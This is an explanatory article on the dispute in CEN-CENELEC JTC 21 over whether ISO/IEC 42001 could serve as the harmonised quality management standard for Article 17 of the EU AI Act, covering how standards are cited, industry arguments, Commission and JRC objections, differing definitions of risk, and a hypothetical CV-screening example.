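# The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act in CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Working Group 2

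## How a standard gains legal effect under the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, processes and reviews by which an organisation directs its development or use of AI. European standardisers had to decide whether they could adopt it unchanged as the quality management standard for the European Union's AI Act, which would give companies that followed it a legal presumption of compliance. They decided they could not. In 2026 ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard without that legal effect, while a separate standard, EN 18286, gained it.

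### What Article 17 requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places many of its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk uses include hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Articles 9 to 15 cover the AI system itself, including its risks, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system "that ensures compliance with this Regulation" and to document it in written policies, procedures and instructions.

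The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 17* page, lists thirteen points that the quality management system must cover at a minimum. The first is a strategy for regulatory compliance, including how the provider will go through conformity assessment and handle later modifications to the product. Several points cover engineering: design control and verification, quality assurance during development, and testing before, during and after development. The provider must also name the technical specifications it applies and set out how it manages data, from acquisition and labelling to retention. Three points cover duties set out elsewhere in the Act, namely the risk management system of Article 9, post-market monitoring under Article 72 and the reporting of serious incidents under Article 73. The rest concern communication with authorities and customers, record-keeping,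 resources (including security of supply) and an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

Most of these points refer to a particular high-risk system or to another article of the Act. A firm could have an excellent quality department in the ordinary commercial sense and still fall short of Article 17, for instance because it had no written procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

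The law lets providers scale the system to their size, provided they keep the rigour that compliance requires. Those already under quality management duties in sectoral EU law may include the Article 17 points in their existing system, and banks and other financial institutions can meet most of the obligation by following their existing governance rules. Providers also have more time than first planned, because an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Its second recital, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives "the delayed preparation of standards" as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

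### From request to citation

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support EU legislation. The process begins with a standardisation request, which sets out the legal requirements that the standards should aim to cover. The Commission issued its first request for AI in 2023, before the Act's text was final, and a revised one in 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the request covers ten areas, one of which is quality management systems for providers, including post-market monitoring.

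The request goes to CEN and CENELEC, the two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies. If they accept it, one of their technical committees drafts the text. Commission officials attend the meetings as "European Counsellors". They do not draft, but they try to catch departures from the Act early. Outside consultants, called HAS ("harmonised standards") consultants, also assess drafts against the legislation.

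The committee then submits its draft, now labelled prEN, to public enquiry, in which the national bodies comment and vote. After working through the comments, it normally puts a final text to a second, formal vote. To deliver standards for the AI Act faster, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed publication directly after a positive enquiry vote, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*.

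A text that passes becomes an EN, and the national members must give it the status of a national standard, according to the cover page of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). The standard does not yet have legal effect under EU law. The Commission must first review the published standard against the Act. It publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the European Union, a step called citation, only if it judges that the standard accurately reflects the legal provisions.

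Adoption as an EN and citation in the Official Journal are separate decisions made by different bodies, and the first does not guarantee the second. Under Article 40 of the Act, in the amended text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* page, only standards whose references the Official Journal has published give a presumption of conformity. People in the trade sometimes confuse the two steps. EN 18286 was available as an EN in July 2026 but was not cited until October, yet BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a July press release from the British standards body, already described it as "providing presumption of conformity".

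The presumption shifts the burden of proof. If a provider follows a cited standard, a public authority that doubts its compliance has to show that the provider does not meet the law. Under Article 40, the presumption applies only to the requirements that the standards "or parts thereof" cover. A standard that dealt with half of Article 17 could at most give a presumption for that half. Each harmonised standard therefore has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to the articles of the law.

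Article 40(1) grants the presumption for "the requirements set out in Section 2" of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. A recital in the European Commission's 2025 request likewise ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. Read literally, this would mean that a quality management standard could not confer the presumption. The Commission nevertheless asked for such a standard, and Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post on the draft, expected that after citation it would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. The 2026 amendment added a paragraph on standards for joint compliance with the AI Act and sectoral product law, which mentions a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together. The amendment did not reword Article 40(1), so the point looks settled in practice more than in the text.

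Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. A Commission spokesperson, Regnier, told Euronews (2025) that the AI standards "are not mandatory" and that providers could develop high-risk systems without them, though with more effort. Under Article 17, a provider that does not apply the relevant harmonised standards in full must record what other means it uses to comply with the requirements for the system. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers practical recommendations in its *Quality management system guideline* for the period before harmonised standards are ready. Such guidance can help a provider comply, but it does not shift the burden of proof, which is why the choice of text for citation mattered so much commercially.

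### What ISO/IEC 42001 contains

SC 42, the joint subcommittee on AI of the international bodies ISO and IEC, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, about half a year before the EU adopted the final AI Act. iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2* reproduces the standard's scope, which covers organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. Both a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and the firm that sold it can therefore implement the standard. Its stated aim is to help an organisation act responsibly "in pursuing its objectives" and meet whatever obligations apply to it.

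ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause structure with ISO's other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and terms. Clauses 4 to 10 set out the requirements, which cover context of the organisation, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate already has internal audits, management reviews and document control that follow this structure, and can extend them to AI.

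The AI-specific content is mostly in the clauses on planning and operation and in Annex A. The organisation has to assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, and assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. It then compares its chosen measures with the 38 controls in Annex A. These are divided into nine groups: AI policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. The organisation then produces a "statement of applicability", in which it justifies each control that it includes or leaves out. Standards in this family normally allow such justified omissions, whereas Article 17 sets a minimum list that every provider must cover.

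Organisations can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001 from independent certification bodies, which issue certificates after an audit. ISO does not issue them itself. A certificate means that the auditors found the management system, within a stated scope, to meet the standard's requirements. It does not show that any particular AI system is accurate, safe or compliant with the AI Act. The same applies to the 2026 European edition, which BSI tells its customers has no technical differences from the 2023 text.

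### JTC 21 and the routes open to it

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Danish Standards holds its secretariat, and experts join through their national standards bodies. Smith calls it "one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory". JTC 21's Working Group 2, officially titled "Operational aspects", handles quality and risk management. It is responsible for both the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and the quality management standard for the Act.

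Its work programme has a similar pair of texts on risk. The adopted international guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, covers how organisations manage risk related to AI. The other text, a draft, covers the risks that an AI system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope statement excludes the management of "risk faced by organizations".

The working group does not debate in public, so outsiders have to rely on published drafts, official statements and what participants choose to disclose. They can only infer any reasons that were not written down. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's part in this process because it was concerned about transparency and inclusiveness. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around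 development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Two agreements bear on the choice between an international text and a European one. ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 to avoid duplicating work, and the Frankfurt Agreement serves the same purpose for IEC and CENELEC. *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026), a set of webinar slides from CEN and ISO, describes identical standards as "the highest goal" and says that ISO leads joint projects by preference. ISO also recognises that CEN has particular needs, including harmonised standards, and either side may proceed separately if the joint work does not give the expected results. Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 could cite the preference for identical standards, while its critics could cite the provisions for CEN's needs and separate work.

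In practice the agreements, together with CEN's and CENELEC's own rules, leave four routes:

- **Adopting a published text unchanged.** This is the route that CEN and ISO prefer for existing publications. The members vote on a new work item and then in an enquiry, and if the enquiry is positive CEN skips the formal vote.
- **Adopting it with European modifications.** CEN must explain the changes and give the modified version a different reference number. CEN and ISO advise revising the international text together first, if they can.
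- **Developing a text in parallel.** Both sides open a project, one of them leads the drafting, and their members vote at the same time. For a harmonised standard the draft includes the European annex, which CEN keeps in its edition and ISO removes from its own.
- **Writing a home-grown standard.** CEN and CENELEC draft the text themselves. They may borrow from international standards, and ISO or IEC may take up the result later.

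The parallel route requires an active project on both sides. It was therefore unavailable for the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 after publication, and only a revision could have made it available again. Conflicts with EU law are also most visible on this route. If the HAS consultants report a lack of compliance before the final vote, the ballot stops for up to twelve weeks while the two committees look for a solution. They can revise the draft, remove its links to EU legislation, or withdraw it from the joint procedure.

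The High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, which advises the Commission, explains in *Alignment between European and International standards* (2025) that Europeans can make an international standard ready for citation through formal additions such as Annex ZA, technical amendments, or both. A standard can therefore be adopted with its requirements unchanged and still gain an annex that links it to a law. However, the annex cannot supply content that the clauses lack, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 was largely about whether its clauses had enough content.

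CEN routinely publishes both international and home-grown standards. In 2025 it issued 1,135 publications, of which 476, or 42%, came through the Vienna Agreement, a share that has barely changed since 2022. Only 62 of those were adoptions of ISO texts. Modified adoptions are very rare, at 0.17% of CEN's whole portfolio. International standards are somewhat less common among those that support EU legislation. Of the harmonised standards that CEN had offered for citation by the end of March 2026, 28.5% were identical to an ISO standard or based on one, and 71.5% had no relation to ISO. Home-grown texts were the more common choice for harmonised standards well before AI came up, though CEN and ISO give no comparable numbers for CENELEC.

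Neither agreement gives a standard any effect in EU law. They determine who drafts and who votes, and at most they produce an EN. To carry a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, like any other EN, would have needed to meet a Commission request, include an annex matching its clauses to the article, receive a favourable assessment and finally be cited.

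## The case for using the international standard

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The following month, *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), a briefing from the law firm DLA Piper, predicted that CEN and CENELEC would adopt the text and that it would "therefore" become a harmonised standard. The prediction left out the Commission's part in the process, but the expectation was reasonable.

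JTC 21's stated policy also favoured basing its work on international standards. In 2024 the committee published its internal project dashboard, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) circulated in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*. A note on the dashboard reads, "Wherever possible, work items in JTC21 are based on international work". The aim was to limit divergence and speed up delivery, and the note allows for home-grown standards where they are necessary or more efficient. The European Commission's FAQ likewise describes European work as relying "preferably" on international standards, provided they match the Act.

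By August 2024 JTC 21 had adopted ISO/IEC texts on AI terminology, machine learning frameworks, the data life cycle and risk guidance. It had also declined to develop its new standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, because it considered the European context too specific. It therefore followed the policy of using international standards for background texts, but not for standards that had to cover the Act's own requirements. Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 needed to show that an international standard could still cover quality management.

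### What industry asked for

A call to "use the international standard" can mean that the Commission should cite ISO/IEC 42001 as it stands, that it should cite a version with European modifications, or that JTC 21 should reuse the text in a new standard. Industry papers often don't specify which.

No named company or association is known to have publicly asked for ISO/IEC 42001 to be cited unchanged for Article 17. The closest is *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). The ICC calls ISO/IEC 42001 the "cornerstone" of the international AI standards and wants regional standards to be identical to ISO/IEC texts "wherever possible". It also suggests that governments could treat conformance with a standard as sufficient to meet a legal requirement. But the paper is addressed to policymakers everywhere and makes no specific request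 about Article 17. The ICC also concedes that standards often grow out of the needs of developers and deployers rather than those of regulators, which is close to the Commission's objection to ISO/IEC 42001.

In *Status and challenges in the standardization of high-risk requirements* (2024), the German digital industry association Bitkom asked for "clear priority" for adopting existing ISO standards on AI, without naming any. Five months later, its *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* (2025) proposed quality management that builds on ISO 9001 or, for AI-specific matters, on ISO/IEC 42001. Bitkom wanted JTC 21 to write technical requirements that companies could meet within the systems they already run, rather than define a separate quality management system for AI. This proposal to build on the international standard does not go as far as asking the Commission to cite it.

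On 20 May 2025, DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels association of the digital industries, wrote in *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* that existing international standards could meet most regulatory needs, "even in emergent areas like AI", and that Europe should adopt them fully. But on 4 June, it wrote in *Digital simplification package* that for the AI Act existing international standards "cannot simply be reused or slightly adapted", and that many new ones had to start from scratch. Each claim suited its paper's purpose, since the May paper was about reforming the standardisation system and the June paper argued for more time. Even so, the June statement is a notable concession from an association that favours alignment with international standards.

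No group clearly supported European modifications either. DIGITALEUROPE complained in May that European adaptations of global standards add development time, cost and technical barriers to trade. BusinessEurope, the employers' confederation, welcomed the flexibility the Commission's omnibus proposal brought to the AI Act, but that is separate from the choice of standard. No statement on ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 has been found from BusinessEurope, the American technology associations ITI and BSA, or individual members of SC 42. They may have made requests on the subject inside the working group or through national bodies.

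The request to reuse the text met little resistance. The August 2024 dashboard already described the planned European quality management standard as building on several ISO/IEC standards, including ISO/IEC 42001.

### One system, one audit, lower cost

A company that sells AI in Europe, Asia and North America has a commercial reason to want one management system, audited by one certification body, with a certificate it can show to both customers and regulators. The ICC argues that duplicate or conflicting standards and compliance schemes raise the cost of doing business, especially for small firms. Bitkom points out that 1.25 million sites worldwide already hold ISO 9001 certificates. That figure supports building on ISO 9001 more than it supports using ISO/IEC 42001, which was less than two years old at the time.

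The cost of a separate European standard is harder to establish. DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) lists compliance staff at about €100,000 a year, external certification assessments at more than €200,000, and 10–20% of management time. These figures come from an industry lobby and cover compliance with the AI Act in general, so they do not isolate the extra cost of a quality management standard that differs from ISO/IEC 42001. Much of the expense would remain whichever text the Commission cited, because Article 17 would still require the same procedures.

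The single audit also has less benefit than it first appears. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring tools, check their own quality management system without an outside body. For them, citing ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved some duplicate paperwork but not a second compulsory audit. The argument is stronger for makers of regulated products such as medical devices, who often face an outside assessment anyway. But many of them already have a sectoral quality system, and the Act lets them include the Article 17 points in it.

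A company can in principle meet both EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 with one set of procedures, since BSI, which sells both standards, describes EN 18286 as aligned with ISO/IEC 42001. The company would still have to work out where the two differ and keep evidence for each. The 2026 amendment also reduces the burden on small firms. According to its recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, it lets all small and medium-sized enterprises meet the quality management obligation in a simplified way, which only microenterprises could do before.

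### The High-Level Forum's ratings

The January 2025 report of the High-Level Forum is the fullest public comparison of international and home-grown standards. Orgalim, the federation of Europe's technology industries, led the work. Participants included five member states (Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden), CENELEC, the telecoms standards body ETSI, and industry groups such as BusinessEurope and DIGITALEUROPE. The four organisations that represent consumers (ANEC), environmental groups (ECOS), trade unions (ETUC) and small businesses (SBS) in European standardisation also took part. The participants listed benefits and risks in a written consultation and discussed them online. They rated most of them as low, medium or high in importance, and no item ended up with a low rating.

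| Route to a harmonised standard | Benefits rated high | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| International standard | One standard for global sales, with lower compliance costs; better experts; more incentive for European firms to join international work; global influence on topics that matter to Europe; no trade barriers under WTO rules | Formal EU requirements that distract experts from technical quality; weaker reflection of European values; lack of funding; higher cost of taking part; tight budgets of national bodies |
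| Home-grown standard | More European influence on the content; closer focus on EU policy; funded access for civil society | The same formal EU requirements; extra costs and lost competitiveness if other regions do not take the standard up; too few experts in niche sectors |

International standards have both more high-rated benefits and more high-rated risks, five against three in each case. These ratings are negotiated opinions, not measurements. The group had hoped to collect data on how far European and international standards diverge, but could not obtain conclusive figures.

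Moreover, its case study was machinery. The participants had planned to look at AI too, but they passed their findings to another group working on AI standards and dropped the topic. Machinery makers work with many mature international standards, but Smith, editor of the European quality management standard, wrote in 2025 that the regulator was asking for AI standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". The general advantages of international standards may well carry over to AI, but the report contains no evidence on whether ISO/IEC 42001 had them in this case.

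The argument about expertise has some support from JTC 21 itself. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) reproduces a presentation to member states in which the committee's secretariat listed the large number of experts new to drafting standards among its difficulties. SC 42 had already finished a management system standard. However, the two committees share some of the same experts. JTC 21's dashboard lists, for example, the same French editor for a text on the robustness of neural networks at both the international and the European level. The people added by adopting an international text are therefore mostly from outside Europe, and the High-Level Forum rated their competition over content as a medium risk.

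Supporters also hoped that Europe would gain influence abroad. DIGITALEUROPE (2019) was already urging the EU institutions to promote international AI work so that the resulting standards would take account of European policy aims. This is a good reason to join a committee while it is drafting, but it was a weaker reason to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, since SC 42 had finished the text before the Act was final. Standards written in Europe offer a different kind of influence, because national members in 34 countries implement each EN and other regions may copy it later, a benefit that the High-Level Forum rated as medium.

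The trade argument rests on the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Under its code of good practice, standards bodies should use relevant international standards as a basis for their own, except where these would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because they give too little protection. A standards body can use a text as a basis without copying it word for word, so a European standard that reuses parts of ISO/IEC 42001 and adds what Article 17 requires arguably satisfies the rule. The Commission could also invoke the exception, given its view that ISO/IEC 42001 addresses a different kind of risk. Under trade rules, whoever departs from the international text must explain why, but the rules did not oblige Europe to cite it.

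### Who takes part in international committees

Critics of the international route say it moves decisions to places where civil society is weaker. The High-Level Forum rated this as a high risk, and rated the established funding for civil society as a high benefit of home-grown work. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission put average yearly EU grants at €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for SBS. These grants cover all their standardisation work, not only AI. The Commission acknowledged that the four organisations still struggle to contribute to international standards, chiefly because the processes are long and expensive and skills are scarce.

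Groups such as SBS and ETUC have more of a foothold in JTC 21. SBS convenes Working Group 2, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The Commission did not define "independents", and the results are on an internal platform. Corporate Europe Observatory maintains that large technology companies dominate the committee. Bitkom, by contrast, complained in 2024 that non-technical Commission representatives were so active in the discussions that some experts held back their views.

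The objection is strongest against adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. Groups that had no part in drafting the standard could comment on it in a European enquiry, but this route does not allow changes to its requirements. A European text that borrows from the standard can still be amended at that stage, which answers much of the objection while keeping the international material.

### Speed and the missed deadlines

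Speed looked like the strongest argument, because ISO/IEC 42001 was already available and the European texts still had to be produced. The Commission's 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025, a deadline they missed. A draft of the revised request moved the deadline to August 2025, according to DIGITALEUROPE, but by April 2025 CEN and CENELEC were telling Euronews that the work would run into 2026. The Commission adopted the revised request in 2025 with a deadline of August 2026, when the first high-risk obligations were due to apply.

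In October 2025 the two organisations' technical boards stepped in. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced a small drafting group to finish the six most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Companies were also worried about what would come after publication. *Making digital regulation work*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, summarises interviews with 23 European AI providers, including Mistral and Helsing. It concludes that most organisations, especially smaller ones, would have too little time to implement the standards once they were finished.

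An existing standard would have let firms start earlier, but an early start was of little use unless the standard was cited. JTC 21's dashboard for August 2024 already marked ISO/IEC 42001 "Will not be harmonised by the EC". Even standards submitted for citation can be delayed. DIGITALEUROPE reported that, until mid-2022, the HAS consultants positively assessed only about 19% of the standards they received, across all areas of EU law.

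Citing ISO/IEC 42001 would not have solved the wider delay either, since quality management was only one of ten areas in the request. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), drawing on a JTC 21 advisory group's report, noted that the supporting international standards were not due until April to September 2026. The European quality management draft was among the first ready for public enquiry, in late 2025.

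The EU responded to the delay with a 2026 amendment that postponed the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Bitkom had asked for at least 24 more months for both groups. DIGITALEUROPE had argued that industry needs at least 12 months after a standard is cited to build it into products and processes. The Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, which gave providers of Annex III systems at least 13 months before their obligations apply.

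## The objections of the Commission and the Joint Research Centre

JTC 21's dashboard recorded in August 2024 that the European Commission would not harmonise ISO/IEC 42001. The reasons can be traced through four documents, dating from May 2023 to June 2025, from the Commission and its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC). The documents differ considerably in authority.

### Four documents of unequal weight

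In May 2023 the JRC published *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, which covered the standards that JTC 21 was then considering. Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) found that international standards already met part of what the Act required. European standards were planned for many of the remaining gaps. They called their work an "independent expert-based analysis". It came out seven months before ISO/IEC 42001 and about a year before the final Act, so it could at most compare drafts of the two.

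At a Commission webinar on 30 May 2024, Tatjana Evas of DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for the Act, explained how the law treats risk and quality. Josep Soler Garrido of the JRC then compared the law with existing standards, including the finished ISO/IEC 42001. One of his slides, in the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), covers both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management. It lists four areas of misalignment: objectives and terminology, the focus on organisations, the focus on guidance, and gaps in technical coverage. The slides carry the Commission's name but have no legal force.

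The JRC's policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (October 2024) is the fullest statement of the objections. It calls ISO/IEC 42001 "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act" and cites only the webinar for this verdict. It cites the 2023 analysis for a more general point, that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI. According to the brief's disclaimer, the views are purely those of its seven authors and not necessarily the Commission's official position.

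Soler Garrido and Evas contributed to all three documents, and Antoine-Alexandre André, also of DG CNECT, co-wrote the analysis and the brief. The documents are therefore best read as one position that a small group of officials developed over a year and a half.

The fourth document is the revised standardisation request, C(2025) 3871, published as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It sets only general conditions that harmonised standards for the Act have to meet, and does not mention ISO/IEC 42001. It has legal force, unlike the webinar and the brief, which criticise the standard by name.

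Some members of JTC 21 seem to have shared the criticism. Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* (2026) that representatives in JTC 21 considered the ISO/IEC definition of risk insufficient for the Act and the focus on organisations unsuitable. They interviewed two of the committee's standard-setters off the record and also relied on a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, itself a critic of the process. They quote the Commission as saying it was involved in this standardisation work "much more than usual", so the objections inside the committee may partly have come from the Commission.

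### Two definitions of risk

Clause 3.7 of ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and a note explains that an effect is a positive or negative deviation from the expected. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk more fully as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves objectives out of its definition, but it requires the organisation to identify the risks that "aid or prevent" achieving its AI objectives, which the organisation sets itself.

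The AI Act's definition of risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be, so a risk cannot be positive. The European Commission noted in its slides that this definition matches other EU product legislation and ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide on safety in standards. ISO and IEC use this definition for product safety and a different one for managing organisations, so the dispute was not between a European and an international idea of risk.

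The definition of risk matters most when an AI system benefits some people and harms others. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company can count faster processing for its customers as a positive effect and wrong decisions about members of the public as a negative effect in the same assessment. Under the Act's definition, only the harm counts towards the risk.

This objection loses some force because ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations use the Act's definition of risk. A note to clause 6.1.1 leaves each organisation to adopt a view of risk suited to its context, and gives the definition in Guide 51 as one option. A provider of high-risk systems could therefore follow the standard and use the Act's definition throughout, but another could follow it without using that definition. If the Commission had cited the standard, authorities would have had to presume that both complied.

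### The organisation and the AI system

In its brief, the JRC asks for standards that "complement" the organisation-centred view of international documents with a view centred on AI systems and products. The standards should follow a product from its first design to monitoring after sale. This reflects the nature of the Act, which André summarises in *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, a set of slides from shortly after the political agreement, as product safety legislation ("AI systems are products") with an added layer for fundamental rights. The Commission's guide to product rules, quoted in the webinar slides, gives "quality" a special meaning in EU product law, namely the level of safety and other public policy goals that the legislation aims at.

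Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set the boundaries of its management system, so it can seek certification for only part of its business. Within those boundaries, it may determine risks for each AI system or for "groupings of AI systems". A given high-risk product may therefore get little individual attention, whereas Article 17 of the AI Act binds every provider of a high-risk system.

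However, Article 17 also regulates an organisation. Any quality management system consists of procedures, responsibilities and records, so ISO/IEC 42001 cannot be faulted for dealing with them. The objection must concern the purpose of the procedures. In ISO/IEC 42001 they serve objectives that the organisation chooses, within its legal obligations, while under Article 17 they must ensure that the provider and its high-risk systems comply with the Act. The point about products applies more directly to standards for Article 9, which deals with the risks of the AI system itself.

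### Guidance and checkable requirements

The webinar slide lists "focus on guidance" and "limited requirements" as objections to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 together. These objections fit ISO/IEC 23894 much better. According to its abstract, that standard "provides guidance" on managing AI risk, and the JRC brief notes that documents containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, are requirements that certification bodies already audit.

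A narrower version of the objection applies to ISO/IEC 42001. Many of its requirements oblige the organisation to have a process without specifying what the process must achieve. Clause 6.1.1, for example, requires criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks but does not specify which risks are acceptable. According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and leaves organisations to draw on other frameworks for risk, life cycle and data quality management. Annex B contains detailed advice on the controls, but the organisation only has to "consider" it.

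The European Commission's request calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" and practical methods of assessing compliance, where applicable. The brief asks for explicit criteria and priorities that providers must observe. Neither document demands a fixed rule for every product. The brief accepts that standards need not prescribe specific measures against risk for each AI system, and warns that too many requirements, especially abstract ones, would be "highly counterproductive". It supports a standard that lets providers choose their methods but also lets an outsider check whether the choice was sound.

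### Gaps against Article 17 and parts worth reusing

Neither the webinar nor the brief contains a clause-by-clause comparison of ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17. The slide mentions "gaps in technical coverage" without listing them. The brief lists what a new standard should cover, including planning, resources, product requirements, design and development techniques, risk management and a "robust" post-market monitoring system. This implies that ISO/IEC 42001 did not adequately cover at least some of these items, but the brief does not identify which ones.

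Some gaps exist simply because ISO/IEC 42001 was finished before the Act, so it could not set out a strategy for the Act's conformity assessment or a procedure for reporting serious incidents under Article 73. The 2025 request added a requirement that CEN and CENELEC cover technical documentation, which is mandatory under Article 11 of the Act, in other standards, particularly the one on quality management. It does not request a separate standard on the subject.

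Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that the standard brings in the law indirectly. An organisation must commit in its AI policy to meeting applicable requirements, and must determine what interested parties, such as regulators, require of it. A provider subject to the Act would therefore have to consider Article 17. But under clause 4.2, the organisation also decides which of these requirements it will address through the management system, and a general promise to obey the law is not evidence that a company has obeyed it. The presumption of conformity is useful only if the standard sets out what the law requires in more detail than the law does.

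The brief finds "some relevant clauses at the technical and organizational levels" in ISO/IEC 42001, but does not identify them. A new quality management standard could reference these clauses as long as it kept to the risks and objectives in the Act. The brief also recommends the quality management standards used under existing product safety laws as a model. One of these is ISO 13485 for medical devices, so the objection to ISO/IEC 42001 was not simply that it is an international standard.

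Under the request, a clause that only points to another standard may not claim to cover the legal requirement that the other standard addresses. The drafters therefore could not meet Article 17 just by referring to ISO/IEC 42001. They had to write the relevant requirements into the European text, even where they took the substance from the international standard.

### The legal test for international standards

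Under Article 40(3) of the Act, participants in standardisation are to strengthen global cooperation and take into account existing international AI standards "that are consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". This favours international standards that meet the condition, but the article does not specify what happens to those that fail it.

Recital 16 of the European Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC allows them to base harmonised standards fully or partly on ISO or IEC texts, but says that for the AI Act they should do so only if "compatibility with the purpose and approach of that Regulation can be ensured". Compatibility requires consistency with the Act's definitions, objectives, requirements and obligations, as well as with Union values and principles. A technically excellent international standard could still fail this test because it was written for another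 purpose.

A recital explains a decision and helps readers interpret it, but the binding conditions are in the decision's articles and annexes. Annex II is more flexible than recital 16 on some points:

- **Definitions.** A harmonised standard may not contradict a definition in the Act. It may use one that merely differs, if its foreword and its annex on the law explain the difference and the annex says that the Act's definition prevails.
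- **Coverage.** The quality management standards must cover all elements of Article 17 "comprehensively". An individual standard that covers only part of the relevant requirements must list what is missing.
- **Purpose.** The standard may not contradict the purpose and scope of the Act, and it must focus primarily on the specific hazards and risks of high-risk AI systems.

On this reading, the definition of risk alone might not have ruled out ISO/IEC 42001. Harm is one kind of negative deviation from the expected, so the two definitions arguably differ without contradicting each other, and an annex could have dealt with the difference. Coverage and purpose were harder obstacles, since no annex could add the missing procedures or change what the standard was written to do. In theory, the Commission could have cited ISO/IEC 42001 for a few elements of Article 17, such as the accountability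 framework, and another standard for the rest. No public proposal to do this is known.

JTC 21's dashboard had recorded that the standard was ruled out ten months before the 2025 request, so the request cannot have been what first ruled it out. Committee members already knew the Commission's position on this standard when the request put general conditions into a formal decision.

### An illustration: a CV-screening tool

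A hypothetical company sells software that screens CVs for employers, a high-risk use under the Act. In tests before release, the tool wrongly rejects 12% of suitable applicants from one ethnic group and 6% of those from the others.

Suppose first that the company follows only ISO/IEC 42001. Clause 6.1.2 requires it to assess the potential consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, so it must consider the rejected applicants. It then estimates how likely the consequences are, where applicable, determines the level of risk and compares the result with the company's own risk criteria. If those criteria allow a difference of up to ten percentage points, the six-point gap counts as acceptable.

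If the gap exceeds the criteria, clause 6.1.3 requires the company to choose a treatment. It might retrain the model, have a person review the rejections or restrict how employers use the tool. It then draws up its statement of applicability and a treatment plan. The designated managers must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. An auditor can check that all this happened, but the standard itself sets no limit on the difference between the groups.

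The company's AI policy must still commit it to meeting applicable requirements, and EU discrimination law covers hiring whether or not the company is certified. That law may well give the company a reason to reduce the gap. But the duty would then come from the law rather than the standard, so certification would be poor evidence that the company has complied.

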